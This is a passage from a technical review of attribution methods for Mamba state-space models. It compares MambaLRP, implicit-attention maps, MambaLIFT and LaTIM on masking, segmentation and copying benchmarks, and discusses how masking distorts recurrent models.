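MambaLRP treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, a rule that Rezaei Jafari's co-authors published with Ali and Wolf in 2022. After these changes, a user only has to compute gradient times input as usual. On reviews and photographs, the sum of the relevance scores is then much closer to the class score. Their sum still doesn't match it exactly because biases contribute to the class score but belong to no input.

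The S6 repair can hide a token's effect on the output. In the example with the shrinking state, token 1 now gets 1.10 and token 2 gets 0, so the total is right. But if token 2 had been 0, the state would have stayed at 3, so token 2 lowered the output by 1.90. Gradient times input at least gave token 2 a negative score, which has the correct sign. The implicit attention matrix misses this effect too.

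Transformers involve a similar choice because their attention weights also depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance scores with the effect of deleting one token at a time. Treating the attention weights as constants in the middle and late layers helped the scores match that effect most. In earlier layers, a rule that also sends relevance through the weights could do better. If Mamba behaves similarly, MambaLRP might work best with the S6 parameters held constant only in the later layers.

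### The same matrix, used differently

Once the S6 parameters are constants, the output of one channel is y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j with fixed weights, and these weights are the entries of the S6-only matrix. The gradient of y_i with respect to x_j is therefore α_ij. Let g_i be the gradient of the class score with respect to y_i. By the chain rule, the relevance of token j is

R_j = x_j Σ_{i≥j} g_i α_ij

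Adding up over all tokens gives Σ_i g_i y_i, which is the relevance that arrived at the recurrence's output, so the layer conserves it.

In the three-token example from the matrix derivation, if the class score depends only on the last output, with a gradient of 1, the relevances equal the tokens' contributions to that output: 0.9, 0.9 and 3. Raw attention would use only the weights: 0.45, 0.9 and 1.

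The other repairs extend this to the rest of the block. A constant sigmoid in SiLU corresponds to the matrix Z in the full-layer formula, and the convolution is already the matrix M. Relevance that returns through the recurrence therefore follows the full-layer matrix H, at half weight because of the gate repair. The other half goes through the gate's branch to the current token, from which the gate was computed. MambaLRP therefore gives a token some credit for opening its gate, while the full-layer matrix gives it none. The correspondence is exact for LRP-0, but MambaLRP's image version changes it slightly by using a different rule for the convolution.

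MambaLRP and Mamba-Attribution start from closely related weights, but MambaLRP then multiplies the weights by the values they act on and keeps negative results. It also uses every row of the matrix, in proportion to how much each output matters for the class. It keeps the channels separate, so opposite weights in two channels need not cancel as they do in Mamba-Attribution's average.

Between layers, MambaLRP uses the network's actual linear weights, whereas rollout assumes that all channels feed each other equally. MambaLRP needs no table of every channel pair, because its backward pass follows only the influence on a single class score. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba without optimised kernels, it took 0.43 seconds per biography, compared with 2.67 for Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' implementation of Mamba-Attribution and 22.8 for Integrated Gradients.

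### Scores on images

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the perturbation gap on ViM-S, but on a different scale from Ali and colleagues. They recorded the logit of the predicted class instead of top-1 accuracy, and masked from none to all of the image in steps of a tenth. Since the masked share runs from 0 to 1, each area under the curve is an average logit. A gap of 4.7 means the logit is 4.7 higher on average when masking starts with the least relevant pixels than when it starts with the most relevant.

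| Method | Perturbation gap in logits (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.217 |
| Rollout, S6-only | 2.427 |
| LRP with a normalisation rule only | 2.548 |
| Mamba-Attribution, S6-only | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |

Simple gradient methods are no substitute for the implicit attention matrix here. Even Integrated Gradients has less than half the gap of Mamba-Attribution. Its attributions add up to the correct total, unlike those of Mamba-Attribution, so a correct total does not guarantee a good ranking.

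MambaLRP leads Mamba-Attribution by 76%, but part of that lead may come from the test favoring maps with negative scores. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the model predicts "dog". Masking the cat may raise the logit for "dog" above its original value. A signed map can rank the cat last, so that negative perturbation removes it first. Mamba-Attribution sets negative values to zero, which leaves the cat level with patches that have no effect. The logit can keep rising in such a case, but accuracy can't improve on an image the model already classifies correctly. Identifying evidence against a class is a real strength in an explanation, but the 76% figure doesn't show how much of the lead comes from that and how much from finding evidence for it.

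The scores may also depend on how the attention maps were implemented. For ViM-S, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the code that Ali and colleagues released. If they ran it as published, the maps covered only the last nine of the 24 layers, and rollout omitted the routes through intermediate patches. The scores of 2.427 and 2.676 would then apply to that code, and an implementation closer to the formulas might do better or worse.

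### Which repairs matter

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed the repairs one at a time on ImageNet and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. In a separate comparison, they replaced the gate repair with one that treats the gate entirely as a constant.

| Version of MambaLRP | Gap on SST-2 | Gap on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
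| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate treated as a constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the S6 repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Without the S6 repair, the image score falls almost to the level of a random ranking. This drop is the best evidence in the benchmark for the implicit attention matrix, because the repair makes the gradient of the recurrence equal to that matrix. Tokens do provide information by changing A, B and C, but plain gradients seem to represent it so badly that leaving it out gives a much better map.

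The image score for LRP with only the normalisation rule doesn't fit this explanation easily. This baseline scores 2.548, far above the 0.144 of the ablated MambaLRP, which also repairs SiLU and the gate. The order is the same on SST-2, where the baseline scores 0.877 and the ablated version 0.577. Either the repairs interact unexpectedly, or the baseline handles the recurrence differently from the ablated version. The description of the baseline covers linear, convolution and normalisation layers but not S6. The size of the S6 effect is therefore less certain than it appears from the table, though the complete method beats both versions on both datasets.

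The gate results also weaken the argument from conservation. Treating the gate as a constant sends all the relevance through the recurrence and conserves it perfectly, yet this scores worse than leaving the doubling uncorrected (3.592 against 4.022). Both better-scoring versions let relevance flow through the gate's branch. Giving some of the credit to the token that controls the gate seems to matter most here. The full-layer matrix gives that token none, so including its share might improve full-layer maps too.

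Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose their rule for the convolution, LRP-γ, using the same score they report. LRP-γ strengthens contributions that have the same sign as the output. If contributions of 3 and −2 produce an output of 1 with a relevance of 1, LRP-0 passes back 3 and −2. With γ = 0.25, LRP-γ counts the positive contribution as 3.75, and after rescaling the relevances are 2.14 and −1.14. This reduces large values that mostly cancel and can otherwise look like noise.

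They tried eight combinations of the two rules across the linear and convolution layers, with scores from 4.196 to 4.715. Choosing the highest inflates the published figure only slightly, because using LRP-0 throughout already scores 4.684. *MambaLIFT* reports a much larger effect on VMamba, where using LRP-γ in the convolutions roughly doubled MambaLRP's score, from 1.89 to 3.85.

### Scores on text

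For text, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models of three sizes on four classification tasks. The task in SST-2 is to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in Medical BIOS it is to identify which of five medical occupations a short biography describes. In SNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in Emotion it is to sort tweets into six emotions. The table shows the perturbation gap in logits, with the attention maps again built from the S6-only matrix.

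| Task and model size | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Rollout | Mamba-Attribution | LRP, normalisation rule only | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 130M | 0.078 | 1.377 | 0.857 | 0.657 | 1.190 | 0.877 | 1.978 |
| SST-2, 1.4B | −0.106 | −0.383 | 0.216 | 0.431 | 0.626 | 0.961 | 1.248 |
| SST-2, 2.8B | −0.043 | −0.675 | 0.322 | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.820 | 1.157 |
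| Medical BIOS, 130M | 0.200 | 1.661 | 1.296 | 2.228 | 3.126 | 2.217 | 3.906 |
| Medical BIOS, 1.4B | −0.634 | −2.300 | 1.065 | 1.076 | 3.006 | 3.456 | 4.234 |
| Medical BIOS, 2.8B | −1.434 | −1.908 | 1.937 | 2.241 | 5.326 | 5.305 | 7.083 |
| SNLI, 130M | −0.039 | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.242 | 0.513 | 0.673 | 0.989 |
| SNLI, 1.4B | −0.039 | −0.687 | 0.218 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.656 | 0.897 |
| SNLI, 2.8B | 0.083 | −0.747 | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.343 | 0.731 | 0.899 |
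| Emotion, 130M | −0.787 | 1.808 | 1.808 | 0.389 | 2.003 | 3.079 | 3.523 |
| Emotion, 1.4B | −0.409 | −1.852 | 2.010 | 1.483 | 4.706 | 5.199 | 5.397 |
| Emotion, 2.8B | −1.533 | −4.228 | 4.314 | 0.530 | 3.849 | 5.094 | 5.637 |

MambaLRP has the highest score in every row. Its lead over Mamba-Attribution ranges from 15%, for the 1.4B model on Emotion, to more than threefold, for the 2.8B model on SST-2. Tuning the convolution rule did not contribute to this lead. LRP-γ brought no visible improvement in the language models, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for them.

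The advantage over the simpler form of LRP is often smaller. That baseline comes second in nine of the twelve rows, and on Emotion with the 1.4B model it is only 4% behind. Much of the improvement over implicit attention on text may therefore come from propagating relevance with the actual values and weights rather than from the repairs specific to Mamba. The benchmark has no error bars, so it is unclear how stable the smallest differences are.

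SmoothGrad's large negative scores are surprising, because a useless ranking should have a gap near zero. On Emotion with the 2.8B model, SmoothGrad scores −4.228. Reversing its ranking would give 4.228, which would beat Mamba-Attribution. The larger models' gradients evidently contain information about which words matter, but with the wrong sign. Averaging over noisy copies of the input makes such an error more consistent instead of removing it.

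The text comparison has a weakness that the image comparison lacks, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own code for rollout and Mamba-Attribution when none was available for these language models. They read the map from the last token's row, as Ali and colleagues do for language models without a [CLS] token. But the choice of layers, how the gradient is scaled and how negative weights are treated can all change a map, and a team testing a rival's method has little reason to tune them. A weak implementation could explain some of the more uneven results, such as Mamba-Attribution's fall from 1.190 to 0.341 on SST-2 as the model grows.

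### The ranking reverses on segmentation

Ali and colleagues added MambaLRP to the segmentation test in the ACL 2025 version of their paper, and it scored lower than their implicit attention maps. The following table shows their results for S6-only maps and MambaLRP alongside the masking scores from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. All the maps are for ViM-S.

| Map | Perturbation gap (logits) | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
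|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 2.427 | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 | 71.19 | 77.04 | 49.98 |

MambaLRP scores 4.3 points lower than Mamba-Attribution on mIoU, and lower even than rollout, which ignores the class, but it does far better than both on the perturbation gap. Each paper therefore reports better results for the method it proposes.

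The simplest explanation is that masking tests faithfulness, while segmentation tests plausibility. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe their maps as sparse and focused on distinctive features, such as an elephant's tusks. Such maps cover the object poorly even when they correctly show which features the classifier uses.

The threshold probably adds to the difference, because the few very high scores in a sparse map raise the mean that separates object from background. Negative values may matter too. When Ali and colleagues kept them in Mamba-Attribution, its mIoU was 48.71, lower than MambaLRP's, but they do not explain how they handled negative values in MambaLRP. Setting negative values to zero in both maps, or in neither, would make the comparison fairer.

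But the threshold cannot fully explain the gap. MambaLRP is also 4.7 points behind in mAP, which needs no threshold, whereas keeping negative values lowered Mamba-Attribution's mAP by less than one point. MambaLRP's ranking of the pixels must therefore match the object less well.

Resolution could account for some of this. Mamba-Attribution produces one score for each of 196 patches and enlarges the result smoothly. Gradient times input, and therefore MambaLRP, can score each of about 50,000 pixels separately, and neighbouring pixels on the same object may get opposite signs. Adding up the relevance in each patch and enlarging the result in the same way would remove this difference, but neither paper reports such a test.

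How well a map appears to match human gaze can depend strongly on the measure. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps of Vision Mamba with records of where people looked. On natural images, the maps and the gaze records covered almost the same area, but their linear correlation was close to zero. Two maps that both spread some weight over most of a picture can overlap almost completely even if their peaks are in different places. Like segmentation scores, these scores measure only plausibility, since people may recognise a bird by different features than the classifier uses.

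The masking result is better evidence of faithfulness than the segmentation result. MambaLRP beats S6-only maps on images and in all twelve combinations of text task and model, and no single flaw in the comparison seems large enough to explain all of these results. Users who want a mask of the whole object have good reason to prefer Mamba-Attribution. Independent replication would still help, because inventors of the competing methods ran both comparisons.

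### The missing comparison with full-layer maps

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the work on the full-layer matrix, but the maps they test are all S6-only. This puts implicit attention at a disadvantage, because MambaLRP propagates relevance through the convolution, the activation and the gate, which the S6-only matrix leaves out. On images, adding these components increased the perturbation gap of Mamba-Attribution from 23.0 to 40.0 points of accuracy.

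Zimerman and colleagues do not include MambaLRP in their main experiments. *MambaLIFT* benchmarks MambaLRP and several gradient methods on VMamba, but no implicit attention map. No direct test of full-layer maps against MambaLRP on the same model appears to have been published.

The existing numbers cannot fill this gap. The full-layer matrix improves on the S6-only score by 74% and MambaLRP by 76%, but the first figure is based on accuracy with 10% to 90% of the pixels masked, and the second on logits over the whole range. A given improvement in the ranking may not change both by the same proportion. On segmentation, full-layer Mamba-Attribution has an mIoU of 62.51, 12.5 points above MambaLRP, but a lead in object coverage did not predict the masking result in one earlier comparison.

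The experiment would be simple, since ViM-S and the code for its S6-only maps are public. It would score S6-only maps, full-layer maps and MambaLRP using the same photographs, masking and resolution, and record both accuracy and logits. A version of MambaLRP with its negative scores set to zero would show how much of its lead depends on them. Another version could leave out the multiplication by the input values. If full-layer maps then matched MambaLRP, the parts of the block missing from S6-only maps would explain most of the earlier difference. If they remained well behind, the averaging over channels and the other heuristic steps would be the likelier cause.

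## What masking does to a recurrent model

In a recurrent layer, masking a token removes its contribution and also changes the weights of the tokens before it, because each token helps determine how much of the previous state the layer keeps at that step. This violates the assumption behind perturbation tests that masking removes one token's contribution and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

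### One token, several masks

In the three-token example used to derive the matrix, the inputs were 2, 1 and 3, A_2 was 0.5 and A_3 was 0.9. The last row of the matrix was (0.45, 0.9, 1) and the output was 4.8, of which the second token contributed 0.9. Now replace that token with a mask that has a value of 0 and makes A_2 equal to 0.95. The weight of token 1 rises from 0.45 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the output becomes 0.855 × 2 + 3 = 4.71. It has fallen by only 0.09, a tenth of the contribution in the map. Other replacements give other results:

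| Second position | A_2 | Weight of token 1 | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 0.5 | 0.45 | 4.80 | – |
| Mask with the same A_2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.90 | 0.90 |
| Mask that keeps most of the state | 0.95 | 0.855 | 4.71 | 0.09 |
| Mask that clears the state | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Position deleted | – | 0.9 | 4.80 | 0 |

The map describes the matrix for the original input, but the test runs the model with different matrices. The map and the test agree only if the mask has the same A_2 as the token it replaces. Deleting the position has no effect in this example, because token 2 removed exactly as much of token 1's contribution as it added of its own.

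A test should account for a token's effect on the state, since that is part of what the token does. But the 0.95 comes from the mask and gives no information about the original token. If a map scores poorly, the cause may be the map itself or the step size that the layer computes for a black patch.

These effects multiply when masked patches follow one another in the scan. If 20 masked patches in a row each have an A of 0.99, 82% of the earlier state survives, but if each has an A of 0.8, only 1% does. A mask's position also matters because, when [CLS] is in the middle of the sequence, everything from the first 97 patches passes through the patch just before [CLS] in the forward scan, whereas nothing passes through the first patch. The convolution spreads the disturbance further because it blends each token with its neighbours before the layer computes A, B and C.

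The version of RWKV that Zimerman and colleagues tested is less prone to this problem because its rate of forgetting doesn't depend on the input. In the earlier RWKV example, the three tokens had weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If a mask reduces the second token's weight to almost zero, the other two rise to 0.5 each, and the ratio between them stays the same, apart from any effect of the token shift. A single attention layer in a transformer behaves the same way. RWKV-7 should behave more like Mamba because its forgetting does depend on the input.

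### Are Mamba models more fragile?

Ali and colleagues suspected that a greater sensitivity to black patches lay behind some of ViM-S's low scores beside DeiT-S.

Removing patches from an image can sharply reduce a recurrent model's accuracy. In *Exploring Token Pruning in Vision State Space Models*, Zhan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to speed up image models by discarding unimportant patches. They applied a rule developed for transformers to a small vision transformer and to ViM-S, a Mamba-type model. The transformer lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, while ViM-S lost more than 68 and remained 5.7 points below its original accuracy even after extensive fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues attribute the loss to the scan, because discarding patches makes neighbours of patches that were far apart. Their remedy keeps each discarded patch as an empty step, at which the state decays as usual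 but receives no input. With this and a new rule for choosing patches, another Mamba-type model reached 81.7% accuracy with 41.6% less computation.

This is only indirect evidence about masking tests, because they keep every position occupied. Some of the collapse may also come from the transformer rule selecting the wrong patches in ViM-S. The remedy's formulas use the same A at every step, but in Mamba A depends on the token, so it remains unclear how much of its state the model should forget at an empty step.

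A more direct test gives mixed results. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, set random patches to zero in 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of the 16-pixel patches removed, the tiny, small and base versions of VMamba had accuracies of 86.5%, 78.4% and 90.9%, compared with 72.5%, 85.1% and 89.2% for vision transformers with the same size labels. Malik and colleagues conclude that VMamba consistently outperforms these transformers, but their figures show the small transformer ahead of the small VMamba at every level from 20% to 80%. With 8-pixel patches, the small VMamba was ahead, with 44.1% accuracy against the transformer's 25.9%. Swin, another transformer, performed best when most of the image was missing.

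Image models built on Mamba are therefore not fragile in general, although this experiment didn't include ViM-S. The gap in the earlier scores could also arise because DeiT-S is unusually robust. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, a 2021 study of occlusion, found the DeiT family much more robust to missing patches than ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

### Inputs the model has never seen

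Masked images are a problem for any classifier, recurrent or not, because the model learned from intact photographs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and most of the first model's drop in accuracy occurred because the masked images were unlike its training data.

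Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, examined the same problem inside a network trained to recognise birds. When 40% of a picture was masked, the network's internal representation of it was already far from those of ordinary pictures. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) counts this among the most serious flaws of masking tests, because a falling score combines the effect of losing information with the effect of isolating the remaining pixels.

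**Softer replacements.** In the bird experiment, blurred images stayed somewhat closer to ordinary ones, probably because blurring keeps coarse shapes and colours. But this also means that blurring removes only part of the evidence. A blurred elephant, for example, is still a large grey shape. Filling each region with its own mean colour has a similar drawback, and *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that it hides less from a classifier than a single fixed colour does. In a Mamba model, a blurred patch also has its own step size, which may be closer to the original patch's than a black patch's would be, though this isn't guaranteed.

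Masking with a single fixed colour has a different problem, because the outline of the masked area can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for full images. They proposed filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. The correlation between the rankings of eight attribution methods under the two masking orders was 0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.58 with the new filling. Some disagreement between the rankings may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones.

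Image generators can produce the most realistic fillings, but they are expensive and may paint in something that belongs to another class.

**Insertion.** Insertion starts from a blurred or empty image and reveals the most relevant regions first, much as the activation test does with text. The early images are as unfamiliar to the model as heavily masked ones. If the empty image is black, they are the same images that negative perturbation produces, so insertion adds nothing to that test.

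Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked a set of standard attribution methods under 40 masking set-ups, which differed in the filling, the number of regions and the model. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23, so one could often choose a set-up in which a particular method won. When they subtracted the area under one curve from the area under the other, as the perturbation gap does, only 7 rankings remained, and these differed mainly in the order of the weaker methods.

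Their explanation involves the area for a random map. Suppose harsh masks make the prediction fail quickly, so that this area is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect map can then improve on the random one by at most 0.2 under positive perturbation, but by up to 0.8 under negative perturbation. Gentle masks reverse the proportions. The two possible improvements always sum to 1, so the gap depends much less on the filling. This might also help explain why the full-layer matrix gained more under negative than under positive perturbation on ViM-S. If black patches are harsh on that model, positive perturbation leaves less room for improvement.

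Rankings that agree across fillings can still be wrong, for example if all the fillings favour the same kind of map. Blücher and colleagues also used only 100 photographs and two versions of ResNet-50, which is not a recurrent model, for these rankings. The two versions have the same architecture but different training, and mean-colour patches affected them very differently. A difference in sensitivity between ViM-S and DeiT-S could therefore come mostly from their training rather than from recurrence.

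**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues remove the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new model on the masked images and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on masked images, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect missing information. But the map explains the original model, and the new one can learn to rely on evidence that the original ignored. A retrained Mamba might learn a step size that leaves the state unchanged at masked inputs, which would change the recurrent weights again. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each attribution method at each level of masking. Rong and colleagues found that their own method of filling in removed pixels ranked attribution methods nearly the same way with and without retraining, and skipping retraining used less than 1% of the compute.

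Retraining is also biased toward smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed attribution maps with a filter that has no access to the model and so cannot add information about it. The smoothed maps still scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under the test from Rong and colleagues, which takes less compute. The reason seems to be that smoothing makes the masks more compact, and removing one solid block destroys more of an object than removing the same number of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained model was 71% accurate after half of each image's pixels were removed at random, but 28% accurate after a random rectangle of the same size was removed. The convolution in the full-layer matrix also smooths the map, so the map could score better on these tests without explaining the model's predictions any better.

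With so many options, a result from one protocol is weak evidence. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to the settings can significantly alter which explanation method ranks best, and proposes ranking methods across many settings.

### The same comparison with two kinds of mask

*MambaLIFT* is one of the few papers introducing a method for Mamba-type models that test more than one way to fill in the masked parts of an input. The method explains the difference between the class score for an image and the score for a reference image of random noise. MambaLRP holds A, B and C constant, whereas MambaLIFT gives the tokens that set these values a share of the credit or blame.

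Kakati and Puhan tested the tiny and base versions of VMamba, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs to choose the settings and another 1,000 for the final test. They fixed the main comparison, which used mean-colour masks, in advance. They measured the perturbation gap in logits and treated differences of less than 0.10 as negligible. In the main comparison, *MambaLIFT* scored 4.160 on the tiny model and MambaLRP scored 3.876. On the base model, they scored 3.810 and 3.716 respectively.

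| Masks | Model | 95% interval for the lead over MambaLRP | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | VMamba-T | 0.223 to 0.347 | Superior |
| Mean colour | VMamba-B | 0.032 to 0.158 | Superior |
| Blurred | VMamba-T | 0.003 to 0.118 | Non-inferior |
| Blurred | VMamba-B | −0.029 to 0.087 | Equivalent |

"Non-inferior" means that the new method is at most negligibly worse. The result for the tiny model with blurred masks is in this category even though its interval lies just above zero, because superiority also required a significant rank test. The new method has a clear advantage only with mean-colour masks, which the developers had also used to choose its settings. They tuned MambaLRP in the same way, but the new method had an extra setting to tune, its reference image, so it may have adapted more closely to these masks.

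The larger differences between methods remained when the filling changed. When the new method and Integrated Gradients both used noise references, the new method beat Integrated Gradients by about one logit or more with either kind of mask. A random map scored close to zero with mean-colour masks, as it should. The baselines included no implicit attention maps, so the experiment doesn't show how a change of filling would affect such maps.

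### Why the effects of masks do not add up

*MambaLIFT* satisfies conservation to within rounding error, meaning that its scores add up to the difference in logits. The three-token example shows why each score still need not predict what happens when the corresponding part of the input or the network is removed.

Let a masked token have a value of 0, and let a mask in the second position again make A_2 equal to 0.95. Masking token 1 alone lowers the output by 0.90, and masking token 2 alone lowers it by 0.09. These drops sum to 0.99, but masking both tokens lowers the output by 1.80. When token 1 is also masked, the higher A_2 has no contribution from token 1 to carry forward, so nothing offsets the loss of token 2's own contribution.

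No single pair of scores can match all three results. MambaLRP gives the tokens 0.90 each. If the reference consists of masks, with A_3 left at 0.9, the rule in *MambaLIFT* splits the interaction evenly and gives them 1.305 and 0.495. Both pairs sum to 1.80, so conservation gives no reason to prefer either, and neither pair matches the effects of masking one token at a time.

Kakati and Puhan reset separate parts of a layer's scan in VMamba-T to their reference values: the content it carries, the parameters that control the state, and a direct path around the state. The effect of resetting all of them together differed from the sum of the separate effects by 0.54 to 0.93 logits, depending on the reference. For content, relevance correlated only weakly with the effect of resetting it (0.29 to 0.39). Resetting content leaves that layer's A, B and C unchanged, so changes in them cannot explain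 the weak correlation, though later layers still respond to the altered content.

For the parameters that control the state, the correlation was slightly negative. With noise references, the model's memory as a whole accounted for 30% of the logit difference, yet cutting it off raised the class score on average. Relevance and effect agreed closely for very small changes but disagreed for large ones, such as blacking out a patch.

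### What a ranking leaves out

These tests use a map only to sort the input, which creates two further limits that better masks would not remove. First, the size of the scores has no effect. A map with scores of 10, 1 and 0 does as well as one with scores of 10, 9.9 and 0, although the first attributes almost everything to one patch and the second divides the credit nearly equally between two. Gomez and colleagues transformed a map until it showed little more than a single bright spot, and its deletion and insertion scores stayed the same. A ranking test therefore cannot check MambaLRP's claim that its scores add up to the prediction. Second, sorting can lose the sign of the scores. *MambaLIFT* sorts pixels by absolute relevance in its test, so strong evidence against the class ranks near the top.

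Gomez and colleagues also correlate each region's score with the change in the class score when the test masks or reveals that region. Across eleven combinations of model and map, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 for masking but were close to zero for revealing. This measure does use the size of the scores, but it still requires giving the model unfamiliar images, and the change for each region depends on what the test has already masked.

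Redundant evidence causes the other difficulty. For example, an invented model outputs the larger of two inputs, a = 5 and b = 4, and ignores a third input, c. Its output of 5 comes entirely from a. Masking sets an input to zero. The areas below are averages over the whole range of masking, with straight lines between the steps.

| Order, most relevant first | Output as masking proceeds | Positive area | Negative area | Gap |
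|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2.17 | 4.17 | 2.00 |
| b, a, c | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 2.50 | 3.83 | 1.33 |
| a, c, b | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 3.50 | 4.17 | 0.67 |

A map that attributes the output only to a assigns scores of 5, 0 and 0 to a, b and c. Because b and c tie, the map's gap is 2.00 or 0.67, depending on how the test breaks the tie, and averages 1.33. A map that ranks b above a gets the same 1.33, although b contributed nothing to the output. The test gives credit for identifying b as a backup, which affects what the model would do without a but not how it produced the 5.

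Selective forgetting creates backups of this kind in Mamba. If the second token in the three-token example clears the state, A_2 is 0 and the output is 3.9. The last row of the matrix is (0, 0.9, 1), which correctly gives token 1 no weight. If masking token 2 changes A_2 to 0.95, token 1's weight rises to 0.855 and the output rises to 4.71. Under positive perturbation, this rise in output counts against a map that ranks token 2 above token 1, even though token 2 contributed to the original output and token 1 did not.

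## Tests in which the right answer is known

Another way to check a map is to choose a task in which only certain tokens can supply the answer, and see whether the map highlights them. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) gives an example. After the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the model should produce 3, because 3 followed C earlier. A model that does this reliably must use the earlier C and the 3, so a map that highlights F and 9 is probably wrong. Unlike masking, this test runs the model on an ordinary input. The task itself also determines which tokens matter, whereas an object mask shows only where a person sees the object.

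In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) tested implicit attention maps this way on copying and translation, and also compared maps by eye on retrieval. They compared these maps with their own method, LaTIM.

### How LaTIM divides up a layer's output

LaTIM unrolls the recurrence as the S6-only matrix does, but calculates what each token adds to the layer's output, not just the token's weight. It multiplies the weights by the token's values, applies the gate, and passes the result through the block's final linear layer. It also traces contributions back through the convolution to the original tokens and includes the D x_t term that both implicit attention formulas omit. Each pair of tokens then has a contribution vector with one number per output channel.

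Pitorro and Treviso turn this vector into a score in three ways:

- **ℓ2** takes the length of the vector. Contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 in two channels give a score of 0.71, whereas averaging them would give zero.
- **ALTI** measures how much the output shrinks, in total absolute value, when the contribution is subtracted. If the output is (3, 1), subtracting (2, 0) reduces the total from 4 to 2, for a score of 2. Subtracting (0, −1) increases it to 5, so that token gets zero. The scores are then rescaled to sum to one.
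- **ALTI-Logit** measures how far the contribution pushes the model towards the token it produces, and combines the results from all layers.

The contributions don't add up exactly because LaTIM applies the SiLU activation to each token's share separately. If two tokens each supply 1 to the convolution, SiLU turns their sum of 2 into 1.76, but applying it to each share gives only 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso removed this error by training a version of Mamba-2 without the activation. The full-layer matrix avoids it without retraining by multiplying both shares by sigmoid(2), which gives 0.88 each and the correct total. The error seems to matter little, since LaTIM's translation score was almost the same with and without the activation.

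### Copying a string

For the copying test, Pitorro and Treviso trained a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model, each with 13 million parameters, to repeat a string of 50 letters after a separator. They took the maps from the layer where each model does its copying, the fourth in Mamba and the third in Mamba-2. For each copied letter, they counted the matching source position and its two neighbours as correct.

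The AUC in this test is the chance that a randomly chosen correct pair of positions scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong pair, so a random map gets 0.5. It is unrelated to masking. Recall at K is the share of correct pairs among the K highest scores, where K is the number of correct pairs. Recall would be about 6% for a random map that covered only the 50 source letters. Higher is better on all three measures.

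| Model | Map | AUC | Average precision | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | S6-only attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Mamba | Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Mamba | MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Mamba | LaTIM (ℓ2) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Mamba | LaTIM (ALTI) | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Mamba | LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | S6-only attention | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
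| Mamba-2 | Mamba-Attribution | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Mamba-2 | LaTIM (ℓ2) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Mamba-2 | LaTIM (ALTI) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

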